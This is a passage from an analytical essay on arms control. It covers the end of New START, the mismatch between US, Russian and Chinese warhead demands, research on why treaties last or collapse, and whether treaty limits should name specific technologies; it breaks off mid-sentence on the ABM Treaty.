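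One of Putin's reasons for suspending the treaty closely matches the transparency-security tradeoff. In December 2022, Ukrainian drones struck bases for Russia's heavy bombers. Putin said that Western specialists had helped, so by his account American inspectors would be visiting bases that their own government was helping to attack. The war began long after the two countries signed the treaty, so it could have made inspections that were once tolerable dangerous. But Russia had shut the inspectors out four months before the strikes, so the strikes cannot have been its original reason for doing so. Putin also accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat, which suggests that he suspended the treaty partly to punish American support for Ukraine.

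The United States also broke off a dialogue with Russia on strategic stability after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In June 2023 the Biden administration offered bilateral arms control talks without preconditions, but Russia refused to hold them while the United States was arming Ukraine.

### From Putin's offer to Shenzhen

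In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for one year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same and did not upset the balance in other ways, such as through missile defence. The offer could not legally extend the treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) points out that it would have kept the limits without the definitions or the verification.

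New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein discuss a press report that President Trump's envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff had reached a handshake deal with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi to stay within the treaty's limits for six months while talks began. Trump meanwhile called the treaty badly negotiated and said he wanted a new one. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned down Putin's offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that includes China.

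If the handshake deal existed, it achieved little. In June Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, spoke of American signals about bilateral talks but said US policy towards Russia would have to change first, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper. When the six months ended in August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

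Trump called for three-way talks in September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. On 19 November he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen, where they issued a short declaration. Only the last of its four points concerns nuclear weapons, as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) shows. In it the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The preamble adds a general commitment to maintaining strategic stability.

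None of this obliges the three countries to limit anything, or even to negotiate limits. Preventing proliferation mostly concerns other countries' weapons, and governments can reduce nuclear risks with hotlines and launch warnings while their arsenals grow. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. According to Reuters, Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Kimball adds that the three already discuss nuclear matters with Britain and France in a forum that has met since 2010 without producing any arms control.

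Russian officials have since lowered expectations further. Ryabkov said the next day that the summit might become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue the work but had not yet scheduled any three-way consultations on nuclear risks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru.

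### How large are the three arsenals?

Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) gives an estimate of 620 Chinese warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Those larger totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. SIPRI's slightly older estimates, for January 2025, separate the categories:

| | Deployed | Military stockpile, including deployed | Total, including retired |
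|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,177 |
| Russia | 1,718 | 4,309 | 5,459 |
| China | 24 | 600 | 600 |

China has about a ninth as many warheads in total as Russia or the United States, about a sixth as many in its stockpile as the United States, and hardly any ready for use. Each side in the argument can cite the measure that supports its position.

The American figures are the most reliable, because the United States has sometimes published the size of its stockpile. Russia last declared its deployed warheads in September 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 estimate, by Kristensen and colleagues, is about 80 warheads higher than SIPRI's figure for a year earlier. That gap may reflect how the warheads were counted as much as real growth.

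China publishes no figures on its nuclear arsenal, so analysts estimate its warheads largely from the launchers they can see. China has recently built about 320 silos, and the US Defense Department said in December 2025 that China had probably put missiles in more than 100 of them. Estimates therefore depend on how many silos analysts think are empty and how many warheads they think each missile carries. The department estimated that China's stockpile remained in the low 600s through 2024 and expected it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030.

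Trump said in October 2026, according to Kommersant, that China might match the United States within five years. To grow from 620 warheads to the US level of 3,700, China would have to add about 616 a year. Reaching the Pentagon's projection of at least 1,000 by the end of 2030 would take about 95 a year. Even allowing for the Pentagon's figure being a minimum, China would have to add warheads much faster to fulfill Trump's forecast.

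### Why three sets of demands do not fit

Suppose a treaty lets the United States have *U* weapons, Russia *R* and China *C*. The United States wants at least as many as its two rivals together, and Russia wants at least as many as the United States:

*U* ≥ *R* + *C*

*R* ≥ *U*

Putting the second condition into the first gives *U* ≥ *U* + *C*, so *C* must be zero or less. China would have to disarm completely before the other two could agree.

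The United States wants to match Russia and China combined, and Russia wants to match the United States. Without a treaty, these demands produce an arms race. If Russia has 1,550 warheads and China has 620, the United States wants 2,170. Russia then wants 2,170 as well, which raises the American requirement to 2,790. Each round adds 620 warheads to both countries' targets, even if China never builds another.

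Russia has similarly long argued that British and French weapons should count on the American side, and Putin repeated this when he suspended New START. Britain and France had about 515 warheads in January 2025, according to SIPRI. If Russia wants *R* ≥ *U* + *E*, where *E* is the European total, the two demands together require *C* + *E* ≤ 0, which is impossible. Even without China, Russia's demand is incompatible with an American demand for parity.

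A deal becomes possible if somebody asks for less. Let the United States insist on matching only a fraction *a* of China's weapons on top of Russia's, and let Russia accept having up to *b* fewer than the United States. Then

*U* ≥ *R* + *aC* and *R* ≥ *U* − *b*

can both hold exactly when *aC* ≤ *b*. With 620 Chinese weapons and *a* at one half, Russia has to tolerate a deficit of 310. If China grows to 1,000, the deficit becomes 500, so terms that Russia would accept today might be unacceptable in 2030.

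Separate ceilings set *a* to zero. The United States and Russia could each have 1,550 weapons and China 620, which satisfies Russia and gives the United States at least as many as either rival alone. China would have to accept a public ratio of four to ten, worse than the six to ten that Japanese naval officers resented. If the ratio came with lower ceilings for all three countries, China might still prefer it to an equal ceiling far above its present numbers, but nothing China has said suggests so.

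Another possibility is for the United States to keep 1,550 weapons while Russia and China share a total of 2,170. This would limit the combined threat to the United States, but every weapon China added above 620 would have to come out of Russia's share. If China went to 1,000, Russia would fall to 1,170 and lose its parity with the United States. Russia and China would both have good reason to refuse an arrangement that made them compete for the same quota.

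The three countries could also limit only some systems. By SIPRI's figures, the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads, and Russia and China together had 1,742. The United States therefore already had the parity it demanded with the two combined. Russia had 52 fewer than the United States, a gap within the likely error of the estimates. A cap on deployed warheads alone could have come close to satisfying both Washington and Moscow. It would work only while China kept most of its warheads in storage, and Washington would worry about how quickly China could put them on missiles.

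Kimball's proposal is less demanding. The five older nuclear powers would freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze avoids the question of how large a force each country deserves, but it preserves the current inequalities between them. The United States would also need a way to verify the size of China's forces, but secrecy helps protect China's small arsenal.

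### What each government says it needs

China argues that the two largest arsenals must shrink first. On 16 October, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's forces were not remotely on the American or Russian scale and that asking it to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible (Sputnik). The same day, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the country with the largest arsenal should make drastic cuts, and stressed China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

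China's much smaller arsenal supports its argument about fairness, but does not explain why it is building so quickly or why it could not accept a ceiling well above its present force. Its position may be softening slightly. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons. If he meant the stockpile, the United States would be left with 1,700, still almost three times as many as China. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's statement at Shenzhen omitted the usual precondition of deep American and Russian cuts. The omission is weak evidence of a change, though, because a spokeswoman had restated China's refusal a month earlier.

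The American argument is that the United States must deter two large rivals at once. In October 2023, a bipartisan commission created by Congress concluded that the country should prepare for simultaneous Russian and Chinese aggression, and that the planned US nuclear force would not be enough. The worry is that a war with one rival would use up the weapons meant to deter the other.

The number of weapons this requires depends on their purpose. If American planners want to destroy China's missiles before launch, and assign two warheads to each of the 320 new silos, they need 640 warheads for the silos alone, or 41 per cent of New START's limit. If they only want to be able to devastate China in retaliation, the new silos add almost nothing to the requirement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in June 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors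 combined. The demand *U* ≥ *R* + *C* is therefore an extreme version of the American case, and at least one recent administration rejected it.

Russia says it would talk either way. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in October that the Americans wanted to discuss nuclear disarmament and the Chinese did not, while Russia was ready for both (Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster). Russia gives up nothing by saying so as long as China refuses. Ryabkov has also said that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of arms are appearing (Kommersant). That would bring missile defence and conventional weapons into any negotiation and make it much harder to finish.

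### How much did China's rise matter?

The pandemic stopped inspections, and the war in Ukraine mostly explains what followed, including Russia's suspension of the treaty. China's rise had little to do with either. The war also used up the time the United States and Russia could have spent negotiating a successor. When Putin made his offer in 2025, less than five months remained before the treaty expired, and no talks were under way.

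China matters more to the American decision not to take Putin's offer to keep the limits for one more year. A ceiling of 1,550 warheads would have stopped the United States from adding more in response to China, and Lewis and Stein expected American submarines to carry more warheads once the treaty had expired. But the offer was only for a year, and the United States could have used that time to approach China. The lack of verification was a weakness, but the United States had already tolerated unverified limits since 2023, and letting them lapse did not restore inspections.

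During Trump's first term, China's refusal to join arms control talks did not rule out a deal between the United States and Russia. In 2020 his administration demanded that China join any new agreement, although SIPRI put China's arsenal at only about 350 warheads in January 2021. In October 2020 the administration still came close to a one-year freeze with Russia alone, but the two governments disagreed over verification and ran out of time before Biden took office. Biden then extended New START without China.

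China's arsenal has grown by about 77 per cent since then, so the American reluctance is easier to understand now. But even if China had stayed at 350 warheads, the war would probably still have left the United States and Russia with no inspections and no successor treaty by February 2026. Trump's answer to Putin might well have been different, though. The United States chose to have no limits at all, even for a year, and China's rise made that choice more attractive but did not force it. China's growth matters more to a lasting replacement, because any new limit would have to hold for a decade in which China may pass 1,000 warheads.

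## How much do technology and power explain, compared with politics and cheating?

The ABM, INF and New START treaties are famous partly because new weapons or rising states put pressure on them. Anyone who studied only treaties like these would conclude that technology and power break most agreements. Larger collections of agreements provide a check on that conclusion, as do exits in which neither weapons nor national strength had changed much.

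### Studies of why states sign

Vaynman's collection is the largest, with about 225 agreements since 1713. Vaynman uses it to explain when rivals sign agreements and how closely they then monitor each other. The main cause Vaynman identifies is domestic political volatility, meaning significant changes in a state's political conditions that raise the possibility of a shift in its foreign policy. Vaynman (2026) gives leadership transitions and social unrest as examples. Such changes make other governments less sure what the state wants, and Vaynman argues that this uncertainty can make an agreement more likely.

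Here is an example with invented numbers. Arden gains 10 from mutual restraint. If Belmar cheats, Arden loses 12 without monitoring, 8 with data exchanges and 1 with inspections. Data exchanges reduce Arden's payoff by 0.7, and inspections reduce it by 3.

| Chance that Belmar will comply, in Arden's view | Informal restraint | Agreement with data exchange | Agreement with inspections | Arden's best choice |
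|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.8 | 7.5 | 5.9 | Informal restraint |
| 70% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 | Data exchange |
| 40% | −3.2 | −1.5 | 0.4 | Inspections |
| 10% | −9.8 | −6.9 | −2.9 | No deal |

If unrest in a friendly Belmar lowers Arden's estimate from 90 to 70 per cent, Arden wants a lightly monitored treaty instead of an unwritten understanding. Vaynman calls this "hedging". If a new leader in a hostile Belmar raises the estimate from 10 to 40 per cent, a deal with inspections becomes worthwhile for the first time. Vaynman calls this "risking", and the INF Treaty is an example. In September 1987 American officials met Ronald Reagan and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been asking similar questions about Reagan, whom the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened.

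Vaynman uses statistics and archival case studies to test the theory on the making and design of agreements, not their collapse. The theory does suggest one way they could collapse, though data on signatures cannot confirm it. With the estimate at 40 per cent, Arden barely gains from the deal with inspections. If another change of leader in Belmar pushed the estimate back to 10 per cent, Arden would want to leave, even though Belmar had not cheated and the military balance had not changed.

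Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, lists every agreement proposed since 1945, with the dates each was signed and took effect. A 2018 article of the same title describes a dilemma over legal form, in which governments that fear cheating want binding terms but may also be trapped by them. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, reports Kreps's finding that an agreement is more likely to become binding if it builds on an earlier one. None of this measures breakdown, since the list doesn't show how long agreements lasted.

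### Studies of how long agreements last

Budlong's master's thesis at the University of Denver measures how long agreements last. Of the 48 agreements on Kreps's list, it covers the 29 that entered into force, and it counts an agreement as long-lasting if it lasted more than 24 years. Using qualitative comparative analysis, Budlong records whether each agreement has certain features and looks for combinations that go with lasting longer. Budlong finds that long-lasting agreements tend to have a nuclear-armed member and a body for settling disputes, and to lack technology transfers and, more surprisingly, verification.

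Much of this probably reflects which agreements are on the list. A nuclear-armed state belonged to 23 of the 29 agreements, so most long-lasting agreements would have such a member even if it made no difference. Only two agreements transferred technology. The 17 without verification include two voluntary groups of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which have both lasted since the 1970s. States that distrust each other insist on verification and are also more likely to fall out, so a lack of verification may simply indicate an easier relationship.

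Budlong also counts a treaty as still in force if another replaced it, and classes some agreements as short-lived only because they are recent. By the 24-year test, the ABM and INF treaties were long-lived. Budlong acknowledges that the analysis leaves out political shifts and technological change, so it does little to help weigh one against the other.

Nelson's (2013) doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, comes closer. It covers 43 negotiations from 1945 to 2010, including some that failed, and records the terms of each agreement, changes of leader, changes in weapons technology, past conflicts and unstable economies. Nelson finds that agreements with a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures such as notifications and routine inspections, take longer to reach than narrow ones but also last longer.

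Two of the case studies show how hard it is to judge durability. Nelson argues that SALT I did not last because its benefits were short-term, but the negotiators had given its limits on launchers a five-year term. Nelson's example of enduring success is the CFE Treaty, which he credits to intrusive confidence-building measures. Russia had stopped carrying out that treaty six years before the dissertation, though Nelson notes that this raised questions about the treaty's future.

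*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) gives the same treaty 0.4 out of 1. Lippert scores 22 European agreements since the First World War by how long they lasted, whether the parties still carry them out, and whether the parties went to war and why. Thirteen succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed. Lippert then looks for combinations of four conditions: rivalry between great powers, national limits on weapons or troops, demilitarised areas, and delegation to an outside body. One combination that tends to end in failure is great-power rivalry and national limits, with no demilitarised areas and no delegation. The London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty all had this combination.

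Regrouping Lippert's scores by only two of the conditions makes the pattern plainer.

| | Agreements | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power rivals, with national limits | 8 | 2 |
| Great-power rivals, without national limits | 7 | 6 |
| Other states, with national limits | 1 | 1 |
| Other states, without national limits | 6 | 4 |

Great-power rivals have kept six of seven agreements that did not cap national forces, such as those to demilitarise Spitsbergen and the Åland Islands, but only two of eight that set numerical limits. Those two are unusual, since one is the set of peace treaties that followed the Second World War and the other is the 1990 settlement on German unification. If numerical limits made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The true uncertainty is greater because the cases are not independent, as the same slide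 towards war ended several of the interwar agreements.

The pattern indirectly supports explanations based on technology and power. An island can stay demilitarised whichever rival has more ships, but the value of a ceiling on ships depends on what else each side has. But the pattern could equally mean that great powers fight hardest over the size of their forces and care less about remote islands.

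The agreements for Kosovo in 1999 and Georgia in 2008 have the same scores on all four conditions as the Minsk agreements for Ukraine in 2015. Lippert counts the first two as successes and Minsk as a failure, and suggests that Russia may have considered Ukraine too important to lose, which is a political explanation outside the four conditions.

The overall failure rate depends on how researchers count agreements. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) covers 37 agreements since 1918, of which about half succeeded and a third failed completely. In the earlier study, four of 22 cases (18 per cent) failed completely. The two studies group treaties differently. For example, one counts the peace treaties after the First World War as a single case, while the other counts them as several.

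### Violations, leaders, hostility and incompatible aims

Treaties often survive cheating, the most familiar explanation for their breakdown. Nelson notes that violations are frequent but rarely lead a state to abandon a treaty. Lippert distinguishes bargains between rivals, which work somewhat like contracts, from bans meant for everyone. If a rival substantially breaks a bargain, leaving is a reasonable response. But a state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention because another member had used poison gas would gain little unless it wanted poison gas itself.

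Leaders and parties clearly matter, but a president's party predicts little by itself. Three Republican presidents signed the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, and two later Republican presidents withdrew from them, though the party's views on arms control had changed in between. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, examines the old idea that hawkish leaders can make peace more easily because nobody suspects them of weakness. It describes the evidence as mixed, with some leaders acting against type and others as their ideology would predict. The paper is about ratification, so it offers little evidence on which leaders withdraw.

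Most breakdowns happen amid general hostility, but the United States left the ABM Treaty when its relations with Russia were fairly good. Hostility also did not prevent the INF Treaty, which Reagan signed four years after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, blames incompatible aims for the failure of arms control. The United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it, so the three do not mean the same thing by stability. Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need it least. Friendly states have no use for limits, and the hostility that makes limits necessary also keeps states from agreeing on any worth having. Trachtenberg adds that the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty to gain an advantage, and that its largest build-up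 of weapons able to destroy American missiles came afterwards.

This argument is weak because states can make a deal without sharing the same aims, as long as each prefers the deal to the alternative. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the Nixon administration as trying to serve several purposes at once when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. Incompatible aims also existed throughout the Cold War, so they cannot easily explain why agreements appeared in some years and collapsed in others. Trachtenberg attributes the American exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties to Russian violations.

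### The CFE Treaty, Open Skies and the landmine ban

The CFE Treaty gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal limits on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. No new invention had made these weapons irrelevant by 2007, but the alliances had changed. The Pact dissolved in 1991, and by 2004 Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria had all joined NATO. In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the treaty in December. It complained that NATO had enlarged and that some countries had not ratified the treaty's revised version.

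Lippert (2024), in *How conventional arms control failures caused the Russo-Ukraine War*, argues that Russia sought revised or new limits to correct a growing imbalance. If gaining allies counts as gaining power, a shift in power helps explain the treaty's end. But the case does not fit the commitment problem well, because the side that was losing ground kept asking for new limits, while the side that was gaining refused to ratify them for a political reason, the Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. Lippert also argues that Vladimir Putin decided to invade Ukraine once it was clear that NATO would not accept his demands. But a government planning a war has good reason to make demands that it expects its opponents to refuse, so the demands are weak evidence of what would have satisfied Russia.

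The Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights but did not limit weapons. In May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave that November, because Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia and had refused part of a flight over a military exercise. American officials also said that Russia was using its own flights to find targets in the United States, an example of the transparency-security tradeoff. Technology was a secondary cause. The United States lost little by leaving because its satellites could photograph Russia anyway. Russia left in December 2021, complaining that the American exit had upset the treaty's balance and that the remaining members would not guarantee to keep their pictures from the United States.

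All the members faced the same Russian restrictions, but only the United States left because of them. Many of its European allies agreed that Russia was breaking the rules but still regretted the American decision. These allies had fewer satellites of their own and no government like Trump's. We can't tell from this comparison how much each difference mattered, but it shows that the violations alone were not enough to make a member leave.

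The 1997 landmine convention bans anti-personnel mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving it, because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave. The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

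The five governments left the convention banning mines because they had come to think a Russian attack more likely, and the war in Ukraine had shown how well minefields could slow an advancing army. Neither technology nor power explains these exits well, since mines were an old weapon and Russia had probably not grown stronger relative to NATO, which Finland and Sweden had just joined. Cheating was not the reason either, since Russia had never signed the convention. Norway also borders Russia, but said in 2025 that it would stay. Domestic politics is a plausible reason for the difference, because Norway had championed the ban from the start and hosted the conference that agreed the text.

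### Did the surviving agreements survive because they were strong?

Several agreements have survived larger changes in technology and power than those that ended the INF or ABM treaties. One is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but it has required little of its members. In orbit, it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so states could develop anti-satellite missiles and interceptors without breaking that ban. If Russia put a nuclear weapon in orbit, as American officials fear it may, that would be the treaty's first serious test.

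The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts most of its members far more than it restricts five of them. Budlong counts 191 states that have joined. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed and puts no ceiling on their arsenals, so China can triple its force without exceeding any limit in the text. All other members promise not to build the bomb. That is a real restraint on countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have the industry to build one, although American protection makes the promise easier to keep. Among the states that most wanted the bomb, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

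The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a better candidate for a robust agreement. It bans a whole class of weapon, defined partly by purpose, and has intrusive inspections. Its members destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, yet the other members stayed. But by the 1990s the major armies had protective equipment that made gas much less useful against them, and the strongest states had nuclear weapons to deter attack. Most of these states no longer badly wanted the large stocks of chemical weapons they gave up.

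A treaty's survival is therefore good evidence of its strength only if the treaty has stopped a state from doing something that state badly wanted to do. A survey in 2020 would have counted the landmine ban as a success. The ban had seemed secure in Europe for most of its history, when few of its European members expected to need mines.

### Comparing the causes

The table below compares the three survivors with seven agreements that at least one state left, suspended or let expire: the Washington naval, ABM, INF, CFE, Open Skies and New START treaties and the landmine ban. "Present" means that the condition existed, not necessarily that it caused the exit.

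| Possible cause | A departing or suspending state cited it | Present beforehand but not a main stated reason | Also present in surviving agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or spreading weapons technology | ABM | Washington, Open Skies, New START | Outer Space, NPT, chemical weapons |
| Shift in power, including new allies and outsiders | INF, CFE | Washington, New START | Outer Space, NPT, chemical weapons |
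| Danger from inspections or overflights | Open Skies, New START | None clear | NPT, chemical weapons |
| Violation by another party | INF, Open Skies | CFE (disputed) | NPT, chemical weapons |
| Treaty's opponents in government | None | Washington, ABM, INF, Open Skies | Hard to judge |
| General hostility | New START, landmine ban | Washington, INF, CFE, Open Skies | Outer Space, NPT, chemical weapons |

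The second column is biased towards respectable reasons, since a government can easily announce that its rival cheated but will not say that it left because a new adviser dislikes treaties. The fourth column is more useful. At least five of the six conditions also appear in agreements that survived, so none of those five is enough on its own to end a treaty. None of the six is clearly present in all seven exits. Hostility comes closest, but it was not prominent in the ABM case.

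A small number of cases can refute a simple rule of this kind, because one good counterexample is enough, but it cannot show how much each cause contributes. Six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and ten agreements can cover at most ten of them. Even Lippert's 22 agreements cover only nine of the 16 possible combinations of four conditions. The cases also affect one another. Russia left Open Skies because the United States had, so the two exits are not independent evidence.

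Even with more data, it would be hard to separate causes that work together. Suppose a government leaves a treaty only if it has both a public grievance and something to gain from leaving. Removing either would save the treaty, so each accounts for the whole exit, and it makes no sense to attribute 60 per cent of it to one and 40 per cent to the other. The timing of the American exit from the INF Treaty may be an example, with Russia's violation as the grievance and China's missiles as the reason the United States stood to gain from leaving.

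Timing also affects which causes look important. Technology and power usually change over decades, while elections, invasions and discoveries of cheating happen in particular months. A researcher who asks why a state left in 2019 and not in 2017 will mostly find political causes, while one who asks why the INF Treaty was easier to abandon than the NPT will find a larger role for the military balance. On the present evidence, politics best explains when states leave. Shifts in power help explain which treaties were vulnerable, above all those that set numerical limits between great-power rivals. New technology is least often the direct cause of exit, and more often affects how much a state loses by leaving.

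## Should limits name particular technologies or cover all means to an end?

Negotiators choose a treaty's wording, though they cannot stop a rival's economy from growing or pick its next leader. A technology-specific limit covers systems that the treaty names or describes by their technical features. A technology-neutral limit covers anything that serves a certain purpose or has a certain effect, whatever technology it uses.

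### One weapon, two drafts

Suppose Arden and Belmar both keep their nuclear missiles on lorries to make them hard to find. Arden's engineers then invent the Heron, an unmanned propeller aircraft with four-metre wings that circles for a day, recognises missile lorries with a camera and dives onto them. Belmar could copy it within a few years, so both governments would prefer a ban. Their lawyers propose two versions:

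- **Specific:** neither state may have an unmanned, propeller-driven aircraft that has wings longer than three metres and carries explosives.
- **Neutral:** neither state may have any device intended to find and destroy the other's mobile missiles.

| Device | Specific draft | Neutral draft |
|---|---|---|
| The Heron | Banned | Banned |
| A Heron with a jet engine | Allowed | Banned |
| A swarm of Herons with one-metre wings | Allowed | Banned |
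| A large armed propeller drone for sinking smugglers' boats | Banned | Allowed, if that is its real purpose |
| A fighter-bomber that could also attack missile lorries | Allowed | Open to dispute |

An inspector could check compliance with the specific draft using a tape measure, but Belmar could evade it by changing the engine. The neutral draft covers both new Herons, but the inspector would have to find out what each aircraft is for. The evidence may be in its software or in the air force's war plans, which no government wants to show a rival. Neutral wording can therefore make the transparency-security tradeoff worse.

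The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses identifies four problems that new technology causes for existing law. There may be no rule where one is needed, it may be unclear whether a rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may become obsolete. The specific draft covers too much because it bans the smugglers' drone, and too little because it allows the jet Heron. The neutral draft's main problem is uncertainty about whether it applies.

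Drafters can avoid some of that uncertainty by using general words rather than vague ones, a distinction Canfil (2026) draws in *Convergent Flexibility*. An 1885 park rule against "horse-drawn carriages" would not cover cars, but a rule against "vehicles" would, because most people agree that a car is a vehicle. A treaty banning "destabilising aircraft" would be vague, since Arden and Belmar could each defend almost any reading of it.

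To test how lawyers handle such wording, Canfil had 450 law students and practitioners each write an opinion on whether a fictional satellite counted towards a treaty's limit of 1,000 per country. The participants were recruited through American law schools and competed for about $25,000 in prizes. Canfil randomly varied whether the satellite's orbit was familiar or novel, whether the treaty's definition was specific or imprecise, and whether the client was a neutral registry or the government that had invented the satellite.

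The participants readily applied the specific text to the familiar satellite but not to the novel one. On a seven-point scale of how firmly the treaty restricted the satellite, the combination of specific text and a novel orbit lowered the score by nearly five points. With the imprecise text, they tended to conclude that the treaty restricted both satellites. Working for the government that wanted the satellite did not significantly change their conclusions, though it led them to write more about credibility and less about the text's plain meaning.

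The result about wording is nearly true by definition, since a wider category contains more things. The result about clients is more surprising, but participants were advising an imaginary government, so they couldn't lose a job for giving unwelcome advice. Canfil's imprecise text also mixed general provisions with vague ones, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of vagueness.

### Chemical and biological weapons

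The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both kinds of drafting. Article II, in the text published by India's National Authority CWC, defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Their types and quantities must also fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. A waterworks may keep chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, but an army that fills shells with it breaks the convention.

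The convention also includes three schedules, which list chemicals and chemical families. *Next Steps in Expanding the Chemical Weapons Convention Schedules* (Costanzi, 2022) explains that the schedules support the duty to declare chemicals. They do not define what the convention bans. A list gives factories and inspectors something definite to check, which a rule about intentions alone could not.

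Canfil overlooks this distinction in a case study of the novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. The schedules did not list them in March 2018, when somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Canfil concludes that the convention's members could not accuse Russia of a violation, but the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon, listed or not. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) records that Britain did accuse Russia at the convention's executive council of either using a chemical weapon or losing control of one, and of failing to declare its development programmes.

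The omission of novichoks from the schedules mattered for routine declarations and inspections, and the members added them in 2020. Two months later somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that, according to Canfil, was still unlisted. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) again cited the general purpose criterion. The novichok cases are therefore better evidence for neutral drafting than Canfil allows. Russia denied involvement in the Skripal attack, as a government would if it could not plausibly call the weapon lawful.

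Canfil's example of general wording that worked is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use in war of "poisonous or other gases" and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". In 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using powerful new tear gases. The United States had not ratified the protocol but later wanted to, and in 1969 an official review concluded that opinion probably favoured reading the text as covering tear gas. In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war.

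General wording seems to have put pressure on Washington. But Ford's order kept exceptions for saving lives, such as rescuing downed aircrew, and presented the renunciation as national policy, not as a duty under the protocol. American troops had also left Vietnam by then, so the promise restricted them less than it would have in 1965. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention later settled much of the argument by specifically forbidding riot control agents "as a method of warfare".

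The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines its ban only by purpose, prohibiting germs and toxins, whatever their origin, in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. That wording covers germs altered by genetic engineering, a technique that barely existed when states signed. But the convention has no list of agents and no inspections. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and an outsider may be unable to tell how much it needs. The Soviet Union was a party but kept a huge secret weapons programme running into the early 1990s. It did not need a loophole in the wording, because the convention gave nobody the right to inspect its laboratories.

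### "Other physical principles" in the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty was meant to cover even defences that nobody had yet built. Article II defines a missile defence system by its purpose, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying such systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Agreed Statement D, an understanding attached to the treaty, deals with future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. In the text published by FAS, an American research group, it applies to systems with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. The parties agreed to discuss specific limits on any such systems that appeared.

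This became a practical question after President Ronald Reagan began a research programme on missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included weapons in orbit. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences based on new principles. The next day Nitze, in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, reminded McFarlane that the administration had told Congress and its allies otherwise. Until then the administration had held that Article V applied to such systems whatever their physical principles.

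The two readings turned mainly on the words "currently consisting of":

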